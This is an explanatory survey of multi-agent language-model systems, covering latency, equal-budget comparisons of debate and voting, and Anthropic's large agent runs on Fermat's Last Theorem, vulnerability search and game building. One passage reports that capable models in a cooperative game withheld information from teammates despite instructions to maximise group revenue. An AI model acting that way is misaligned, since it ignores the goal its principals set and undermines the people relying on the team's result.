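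Caching is also harder to use with multiple components. The keys and values for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so a provider can reuse them only up to the first difference between two prompts. Five AI reviewers whose prompts begin with different role descriptions can't share a cached copy of the code that follows. A developer can avoid this by putting the code first and the role last.

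*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured the effect of caching in more than 500 sessions in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google researched questions on the web. Caching cut costs by 41 to 80 percent but shortened the wait for the first token of a response by only 13 to 31 percent, so delay has to be considered separately from cost.

### The longest chain of steps

When some calls run at the same time, the user waits for the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. Suppose the orchestrator investigating the invoice plans for one minute, its three workers run at the same time and take two, three and six minutes, and combining their reports takes two more. The agents do 14 minutes of work, but the user waits nine. Speeding up the three-minute worker would not shorten the wait, because the six-minute worker would still finish last.

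A debate among five agents over three rounds has 15 calls, but its critical path is only three calls long because the agents in each round run in parallel. Adding agents therefore uses many more tokens but, in principle, little more time. However, each round lasts as long as its slowest call, and larger teams are more likely to have a slow one. If every call has an independent 1 percent chance of stalling, a round with 100 agents has a 63 percent chance of at least one stall.

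The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits the benefit of extra processors. If s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence and n agents split the rest evenly, the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a job takes one agent ten hours, and one hour of that work cannot be split among agents, a thousand agents could finish the other nine hours' work in 32 seconds. The job would still take just over an hour, a speed-up of 9.9, and adding more agents could never raise the speed-up to ten.

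Amdahl's law leaves out coordination time. The result changes considerably if the lead handles workers one at a time, spending ten seconds on each to write its instructions and read its report.

| Agents | Speed-up by Amdahl's law | Speed-up with ten seconds of coordination per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 57 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.6 |

On these assumptions, 57 agents is the best number, and 1,000 agents take longer than 10. Brooks's conclusion therefore also applies to a team with a single lead, where the delay comes from agents waiting for the lead's attention. Intermediate leads working in parallel would shorten the wait.

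### Why more calls can take less time

A system that makes more calls can be faster, even if the calls run one after another. A call takes roughly the time the model needs to read the prompt plus the time it needs to write the output, and both times depend on the size of the model. If a model reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 100, five calls with 30,000-token prompts and 200-token outputs take 25 seconds. Eight calls with 2,000-token prompts and outputs of the same length take 17.6 seconds, or 8.8 seconds with a smaller model that works twice as fast.

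Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* They built a team from copies of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. An orchestrator gave subtasks to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, which could not communicate with one another. They compared the team with single agents of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters that used the tools directly. The table gives results for runs in which the orchestrator or single agent wrote out its thinking before acting.

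| | Team, 8 billion | One agent, 8 billion | One agent, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds per question | 8.5 | 24.8 | 34.3 |
| GAIA (web and file tasks) | 23.0% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 45.5% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (chains of facts) | 14.0% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 6.5% |

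The team was four times as fast as the larger agent, matched it on GAIA and beat it on AIME, but scored somewhat lower on the other three tests. Żywot and colleagues also highlight that the team took 7.9 seconds and the larger agent 32.9, but those times come from runs without thinking, in which the team scored only 12.7 percent on GAIA and the larger agent scored 20.6 percent.

The team was faster mainly because each model call had less text to process. A single agent's prompt contained all its earlier responses and the full result of every tool call. The orchestrator started each turn with a fresh prompt containing the question, its plan and a brief record of each completed step. A subagent received a short task description, responded once and stopped. The team used 43 percent fewer tokens than the single agent of the same size. The subagents worked in sequence, so parallel work did not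 contribute to the speed. The smaller model did not account for most of it either, since the single agent of the same size still took 24.8 seconds.

Thinking in the orchestrator added only 0.6 seconds per question, because it reduced the average number of turns from 3.6 to 2.0 and tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1, which offset most of the thinking time. Thinking only in the subagents added 6.1 seconds, because each call took longer and the number of turns hardly changed.

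A single agent might achieve much of this speed if it summarised its own history, but Żywot and colleagues didn't test one that did. Their AIME results suggest that the summaries matter more than the number of agents. The thinking orchestrator made no tool calls on these problems, so one model did all the work, yet it scored 55.0 percent, compared with 40.0 for the single agent of the same size. Without the record of earlier steps, the orchestrator's score fell to 36.7 percent.

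## One agent against several on the same budget

Most early comparisons set a team that made many model calls against a single call to the same model. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, point out that researchers rarely controlled for the number of calls, total cost or the number of attempts. A team could therefore look better because it did more computation.

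A single model can also improve with more calls. In self-consistency, a program samples several answers from the model and takes the most common one, much as Google did with Gemini on MMLU. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 70 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority vote over five attempts is right 84 percent of the time. Someone comparing a team of five with a single attempt might credit those 14 points to teamwork, even though voting produces the same gain without any attempt reading another. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 32 percent.

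An equal-budget comparison avoids this mistake by allowing the single agent and the team the same amount of a stated resource.

### Splitting a gain into computation and coordination

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an accounting identity for separating the two sources of a team's gain. Let p_team be the team's accuracy, p_one the accuracy of one ordinary run, and B the team's budget. Let f(B) be the best accuracy that the same models and tools could reach within B if separate attempts never read one another. Then

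p_team − p_one = [p_team − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_one]

The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of extra computation. The identity holds because f(B) cancels out, so a comparison with one run measures only the sum of the two effects.

Nobody can measure f(B) exactly, because that would mean trying every way a single model could use the budget. But the score from any one of those ways, such as a five-sample vote, is a lower bound on f(B). If the vote uses no more of the budget than the team does, coordination can have added at most the team's lead over the vote.

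Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, provide the numbers for an example. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks, with five copies of a model in each debate. Averaged over the 14 combinations, one run scored 0.670, a vote over five answers 0.747 and a two-round debate 0.715. Using the vote in place of f(B), and calculating before rounding, the identity becomes

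+0.045 = −0.031 + 0.076

Debate scored 4.5 percentage points higher than a single run, but a vote on the answers the five agents gave before reading one another's scored 7.6 points higher. The discussion therefore lowered the score by 3.1 points. Debate also used more computation than the vote, because it included the same initial answers plus the discussion.

The loss was largest in arithmetic. Five copies of Qwen scored 99 percent by voting on their first answers, 76 percent after two rounds of debate and 67 percent after five. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few tests, including formal logic, where Qwen scored 55.6 percent with debate and 54.0 percent with voting.

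Choi and colleagues explain the general result with a model of how agents change their minds. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading the others' answers, the agent adds one unit of weight to each answer for every agent that chose it. If every agent begins with 60 percent of its weight on the right answer, 60 percent of the answers it reads will be right on average, so that share is expected to stay at 60 percent. Debate can make the agents agree but doesn't make them more accurate on average. This result depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive. When Choi and colleagues changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence, debate improved.

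A fair comparison also depends on what researchers want to prove. To show that coordination helped, they must compare the team with a single agent that used at least as much of the resource being matched. They can rule out a benefit if a single agent did as well as the team without using more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to record: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. Systems that use equal numbers of thinking tokens, as in Tran and Kiela's study, can still differ in the other five.

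### The Google and MIT study

The largest controlled comparison covers tasks in which agents must use tools and react to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) first tested 180 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark, and later extended the study to 260. They published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

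The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5. Every design had the same task prompts and tools. The table describes the designs and gives averages across the study. A turn is one step of reasoning and response, and overhead is the percentage of extra turns a design took compared with the single agent.

| Design | How the agents work | Turns | Overhead | Tasks solved |
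|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one context | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without a vote | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs workers that can also message one another | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

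Kim and colleagues say in one place that they equalised the budgets by matching the maximum number of iterations, and in another that they matched the number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. The settings they list don't look equal. The single agent could take 10 iterations, the three debaters 27 between them and the three centralised workers 45. The centralised team solved about as many tasks as the single agent but fewer than a third as many per token, which implies that it used about three times the tokens.

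The teams therefore probably had more computation available. This makes their losses more convincing, since the extra computation didn't prevent them, and their gains less convincing. The study also didn't test a majority vote over independent attempts, so it doesn't show whether simple sampling would have produced the same gains.

### Results by task

The effect of a team depended heavily on the task. The percentages in brackets in this table are changes relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent appears as +80.8 percent.

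| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
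| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Across all the team configurations, the average change was −0.3 percent, a figure that hides both the large gains and the large losses.

Financial analysis divides well into separate tasks. In the logs, a single agent searched for news of a merger, opened the company's filings and then followed one lead after another without covering enough ground. In the centralised team, one worker handled regulation and news, another the filings and a third the effect on operations. None of them needed another's findings to begin, and the orchestrator combined their reports.

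PlanCraft shows the opposite case. An agent has to make a Minecraft item from the materials it holds. The single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up takes a single step, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did any crafting. The team spent much of its effort on a discussion that was longer than the job. In longer plans, each step also depends on what the previous steps produced, so the agents cannot usefully work at the same time.

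Software repair falls between these cases, with small losses for three of the four teams. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

### Tools, the 45 percent threshold and the spread of errors

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results and drew three patterns from it. One is that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, because each agent has less of the budget left for using them. The evidence for this is weak. The pattern was statistically significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.002), but not after a correction for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.205). WorkBench has the most tools (16), yet it was one of the three benchmarks on which a team clearly gained.

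Another pattern is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. This figure comes from two coefficients. With b as the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, the fitted effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b

The effect is zero when b is 0.17, or a score of about 45 percent, and negative above that. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94 percent), using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help.

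Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the coefficient that stayed significant after the correction relates the single agent's score to the scores of all the designs, and it mainly reflects that some tasks are easier than others. The coefficient for whether added agents help less on easier tasks, the −0.236 in the formula, went from p = 0.004 to p = 0.105. Chance may also add to the pattern, because a single agent that happens to do well on a small set of tasks is more likely both to pass the threshold and to beat the team. In the final version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. WorkBench is an exception, since a team gained there even though the single agent already scored 62.9 percent.

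The third pattern concerns errors. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the earlier version, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent of tasks, 1.18 times the 53.4 percent for single agents, so the 17.2 figure cannot be the ratio of their failure rates.

The ratio of failed tasks, which Kim and colleagues put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, counts each task once, while the 17.2 estimates, from the tokens in the agents' logs, the extra work that results when mistakes spread. If three agents misread the online shop's invoice and each spends an hour in the wrong file, the wasted work is large, but only one task has failed. An orchestrator that checks the first report can prevent some of that waste even if the team never finds the bug. Kim and colleagues also applied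 the same value of 17.2 to the design on every benchmark, so it doesn't show how errors spread on any particular task.

The full statistical model has modest predictive power. It explains about 37 percent of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, or 41 percent with a different measure of language model ability. A simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36 percent. The full model correctly predicted the best design in 87 percent of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tested it on three newer language models, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, but another team always did better.

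Each configuration also attempted only 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on Terminal-Bench, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way. The independent team's gain on Terminal-Bench is about one more task solved out of 160. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, so prompts tuned for teamwork might change the results.

### The PACE audit of nine studies

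In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi published PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), an audit of nine studies, including those by Tran and Kiela, Choi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Jwalapuram and colleagues. The audit covers 516 team configurations and sorts them by what each was compared against.

Five studies compared teams of agents both with a single run and with a sampled baseline, such as a vote, giving 318 pairs of comparisons. The team beat the single run in 123 of them. In 53 of those 123, it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single run were clearly larger than the noise.

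Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not outscore the baseline in 74 percent of cases. Using the rule about who had the larger budget, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that 356 of the 516 configurations did no better than a baseline that used no more of the matched resource. Another 51 were ahead, and the other 109 could not be decided.

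These averages don't describe teams in general. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The deficit was only 1.2 points in the two studies that enforced some shared limit, by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues. Eight studies had negative averages, but Tran and Kiela's average rises from −0.7 to +0.2 points without their Sequential team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi regards that team as closer to one agent thinking for longer.

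*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) is the one positive study. It compared voting, self-correction, debate and mixture-of-agents at matched amounts of computation. Mixture-of-agents, in which models read several earlier answers and write improved ones, gave the best accuracy for the computation used. The gains from extra computation were largest on harder tasks, reaching 9 points at 15 to 20 times the budget of one ordinary answer. In the audit, the study has an average team advantage of 2 points but counts as undecided because its published curves don't match the budgets question by question.

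In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a five-agent debate with Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.7 percent on 250 difficult exam questions, using about as many tokens as 22 single answers. A vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1 percent with 29 percent fewer tokens. The difference is within the margin of error, so the result rules out only a large advantage for debate. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below voting on the same token budget.

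The debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five agents that answered separately. In a control condition, the agents received messages about unrelated questions and still scored 55.0 percent, so the content of the messages mattered little.

A second test was a hidden-profile task with five agents and four candidates.

| Method | Correct | Tokens per question |
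|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate with unrelated messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote by five agents with split facts | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers with split facts | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate beat voting on nearly the same budget, because more votes only reinforced the choice that the shared facts favoured. But debate still did worse than guessing, which would be right 25 percent of the time, and worse than debate with irrelevant messages. In just 6 percent of cases, every agent mentioned all the facts that it alone had been given. The model is small and old, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current one would pool the facts.

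### Badly designed teams and good ones

An average over many teams includes poor designs. Jwalapuram and colleagues studied six programs that assemble teams automatically and compared them with a five-sample vote on science, mathematics, programming and web research. The vote usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

The logs contain possible explanations for this. In one program, DyLAN, the agents agreed immediately in about 70 percent of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90 percent with GPT-5, so they had nothing to discuss. Giving them all the plain role of assistant worked slightly better than giving them expert roles, 54.4 percent to 53.4 percent. Another program, AFlow, searches for the best team design. Half of its 14 final designs were simply repeated sampling, running one prompt three times and combining the answers.

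Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a team by hand. They wrote 588 problems that require a system to find several investors' trades in long tables of share prices, calculate each investor's profit and work out who reached a target first. One agent extracted the data for each investor and another did the calculations, so no agent had to read everything at once. With GPT-5, this team scored 96.5 percent and the vote scored 57.0 percent at a similar cost.

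That gain is too large to dismiss, but coordination between agents may not be its main cause. Ordinary code assigned the work and made the final comparison, while the voting system had no such code. The audit lists the result among those with unequal tools. Settling this would require giving a single agent the same code and having it work through the investors one at a time.

### Whether teams help less as models improve

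The final title of Kim and colleagues' study expresses a common expectation, that collaboration will become less necessary as models improve. On a fixed set of tasks, this is partly arithmetic. If one agent solves 95 percent of the tasks alone, a team can improve on that by at most 5 percentage points.

Debate can also lower accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models a round of discussion with two rates: a, the chance that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one, and c, the chance that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one. Accuracy rises if it starts below a/(a + c) and falls if it starts above. If a is 20 percent and c is 10 percent, the dividing line is 67 percent. A group that starts at 50 percent rises to 55 after one round, while a group that starts at 80 falls to 76. More capable agents therefore lose accuracy through discussion unless they also get better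 at telling good arguments from bad ones, which lowers c and raises the dividing line.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. After fitting their statistical model, Kim and colleagues tested three of these newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. All three had the same score on an index of general ability.

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 6.7% |
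| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41.2% |

These results fit the 45 percent threshold, since the weaker single agents gained more from teams. But they don't fit the idea that teams stop helping as general ability rises, because models with equal ability scores gained very different amounts. Choosing the best of four team designs after seeing the results inflates the gains somewhat.

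Jwalapuram and colleagues write that teams lose their advantage as models improve, but their evidence is mixed. The quick agreement among GPT-5 agents supports the claim. Yet on the standard benchmarks, they saw large gains from automatic teams only in very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, their strongest models. Their hand-built team also raised GPT-5's score by 39.5 points but didn't help GPT-4o, which made too many mistakes in reading and arithmetic. A team may help only when its members can do their own parts but can't do the whole job alone.

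Models also differ in ways that general ability doesn't capture. *WybeCoder* (2026) is a system for writing programs with proofs that they are correct. In tests with Gemini 3, splitting the work into subgoals clearly beat one agent working in sequence, but it did worse with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* describes a game in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, by contrast, its strongest model shared information best, so training may matter more here than ability does.

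The claim is most plausible when the tasks stay the same. As models improve, one agent can do more of the tasks that once needed a team. But developers then give the models harder tasks, where a single agent again has room to improve. Kim and Liu wrote that smarter models accelerate the need for multi-agent systems if the design is right. This seems to contradict the later title, but they can both be true if Kim and Liu's statement is about new tasks and the title is about old ones. The newest models in these comparisons are about a year old, and most of the teams had three to five members, so the results don't settle what current models can do in much larger teams.

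### Equal budgets and a buyer's budget

An equal-budget comparison tests whether communication between agents achieves anything that the same computation could not achieve without it. A buyer wants to know instead whether a better or faster result is worth its price.

Suppose a single agent costs $1 per question on Finance-Agent and the centralised team costs $3. At the success rates Kim and colleagues measured, the single agent would answer 35 of 100 questions correctly for $100, and the team would answer 63 correctly for $300. Each extra correct answer would cost about $7. Such questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, so a firm might gladly pay that, provided it can tell which answers are correct. The firm wouldn't care whether the improvement came from coordination or from more computation.

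The equal-budget result is still useful to that firm, because the same $300 would also buy three attempts by the single agent, or one much longer attempt. If either works as well as the team, the firm can get the same quality from a simpler system. Voting among attempts isn't always possible, since two reports or programs are rarely identical. For such work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the team with several separate attempts followed by a final call that reads them all and chooses or combines them.

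A team of agents can be worth using even when its answers are no better, if working in parallel makes it faster. A firm that needs an analysis before the market opens, for example, may pay more to get it in time. But some teams are slower. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared one model with a team whose agents separately handled telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning in a simulated Mars rover benchmark. The team took longer and used more tokens, and its decisions did not differ significantly in accuracy from the single model's.

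## Large agent teams on divisible and interdependent work

In June 2025, two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice about agent teams within a day of each other. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, advised developers not to build such teams. Anthropic described one it had already put into a product.

### Reading in parallel and writing in parallel

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains the Research feature of its Claude chatbot. A lead agent plans the research and creates other agents that search in parallel. On Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the searchers did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone, according to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic reported that a single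 agent uses about four times as many as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as a single agent.

The budgets in that comparison were far from equal. Token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from reading more, regardless of how many agents did the reading. However, each search agent has its own context, so a team can read more than a single agent could hold at once.

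Cognition's objection was about agents that write. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first subagent misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. Giving both subagents the original request would prevent that mistake, but the bird and the background might still differ in visual style, because neither subagent can see what the other is drawing. Every action includes small decisions that nobody specified, and these can clash when agents make them separately. Yan therefore recommends a single agent working in sequence, with a second model to condense its history when a task runs long.

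Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than their advice suggests. Two search agents may waste effort by reading the same page, but neither can break the other's work. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that multi-agent systems are less effective for tightly interdependent tasks such as coding, which was Cognition's business.

Ten months later, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition had found some teams that work. In most of them, one agent does all the writing and the others advise it. A review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58 percent of those bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without any of Devin's context, which departs from Yan's 2025 rule that agents should share their full histories. A reviewer that hasn't read hours of earlier work has a shorter context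 and can question an instruction that Devin accepted.

Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large job among several copies of Devin. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't studied, and they wrongly treated the other agents as having the same context. Yan still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Large teams of agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler in well-publicised demonstrations, but Yan points out that those projects had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

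In June 2025, according to Yan, Claude Code never worked in parallel with its subagents and usually gave them only questions to answer. Anthropic has since gone much further with parallel work. In November 2026, it reported an experiment in which a thousand agents contributed to one shared codebase, on a task with an unusually clear test of success.

### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

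Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof like his means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, presents the first complete formalisation of the theorem's proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in August. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

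Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University laboratory, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. Excluding boilerplate, only about 7 percent of the final proof's lines came from the failed attempts.

The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia group had built for this kind of work. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why a large group of agents has trouble editing shared files. Whenever a lemma (a smaller theorem used in proving a larger one) changes, the computer has to recompile every file that depends on it. Agents working in the same files also interfere with one another. Some large projects avoid this by sending all changes through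 a single queue, but then the queue becomes the bottleneck.

Prove2Me instead stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Once an agent publishes a statement, nobody can edit it. A proof can rely on other published statements, even unproved ones. Suppose theorem A follows from lemmas B and C. One agent can prove A assuming B and C, while two others work on the lemmas. When all three finish, the platform marks A as proved.

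Agents need the statements in advance but not the proofs, so an agent can complete the final step of an argument before anyone has started on the first. In most projects, by contrast, long chains of dependencies force some work to happen in sequence, which limits the benefit of extra workers under Amdahl's law.

A Lean statement also removes most of the problem in Yan's Flappy Bird example. The statement contains everything a worker has to know about the rest of the project. The worker makes many decisions while writing the proof, but no other agent's work depends on them, because other proofs use only the statement. No one has to trust the worker either, because any proof that Lean accepts is correct. If Lean rejects the proof, only that worker's time is lost.

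The remaining risk is in the statements, because Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement but not that the statement matches what its author meant. A false statement can waste the work of every agent that relies on it. In another Prove2Me project, one agent built part of an argument on a lemma that lacked a condition. A second agent proved the lemma false, and the first replaced it with a corrected version. Two agents can also write the same lemma in incompatible forms, so neither can use the other's proof. Prove2Me reduces this duplication with a list of milestones, each linked to one agreed statement.

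In the August run, the agents wrote almost all the statements themselves. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans contributed only the one-line goal and occasional comments on priorities. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning about a family of functions, and the second agent dropped its planned method.

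### The thousand-agent run

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second formalisation of the theorem, done without Prove2Me. The table compares the two runs.

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
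| Model | Internal model comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with occasional human direction | Database, Git, one lead agent |
| Mathematics supplied | The goal and public libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence outline, 47 proved lemmas and a public library |

Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. It told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The agents decided everything else about how to organise themselves. During the run, an automatic program told the lead 19 times how much time remained and encouraged it to keep going.

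The agents used a shared Postgres database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Postgres can handle a thousand agents writing at once and ensure that only one succeeds when two try to claim the same task. For the proofs, the team used Git, a system that programmers use to combine changes to shared code. Each agent wrote on its own branch, a separate line of changes, and checked its proof with Lean. It then requested a merge into the main branch, where a grader checked the proof.

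When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In the final run, each agent had its own small virtual machine.

The second team was about nine times as fast, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the speedup came from having more agents. The second team used a newer model, and Anthropic had also changed the coordination tools. The 47 lemmas came from the first proof, and the 60 statements (the final theorem and 59 milestones) gave the second team a plan that the first team had to work out for itself. A run with 100 agents and the same starting material would have helped to separate these causes, as would a run with the old model.

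The November run does show that a thousand agents can finish a job of this size with ordinary tools and one lead, once they have good statements to work from. At Fable 5.2's list price, the run's two billion output tokens cost about $80,000, not including input tokens.

Smaller teams have also written long formal proofs. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me, using two consumer subscriptions, produced 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days from a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty. An earlier project they cite used 30,000 agent runs to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook in seven days, at an estimated cost of $100,000. The smaller team had newer models as well as a better platform, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects with their data.

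### A search for software vulnerabilities

Searching for security flaws also divides easily, since an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't hinder an agent reading another. In a test published in August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to search 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which reports were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

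| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

Much of the coordinating agents' apparent threefold advantage in efficiency came from their freedom to search anywhere. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories, and roughly half of the coordinating agents' finds were outside them. When Anthropic counted only finds in those directories, the two methods seemed comparable in tokens per vulnerability. A developer could give the same freedom to agents that never communicate.

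Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results, so the larger team missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anyone trying to find as many flaws as possible therefore has a reason to use both methods. The coordinating agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this to give coordinated teams an advantage in future, but the like-for-like comparison doesn't yet show one. The model mattered more than the method in this test, as a coordinating team running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities.

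### Building a game with up to 80 agents

Anthropic's other experiment used a task whose parts depend on one another. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five models and three sets of instructions. The first set told the agents to form teams, the second specified the teams, and the third appointed one agent as chief executive.

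All the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. The instructions made little difference. Anthropic attributes the poor quality to the models' lack of taste in games. How much the division of work contributed is unknown, because there was no game built by a single agent for comparison.

The models differed in how their agents handled shared code. Anthropic counted the pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the teams merged. It also used a code-sharing score to measure how much agents worked on the same files. An agent scores zero if it wrote every line of every file it touched, and close to one if it mostly made small contributions to files that others wrote.

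| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large teams | Agents worked in the same files |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Agents kept largely to their own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

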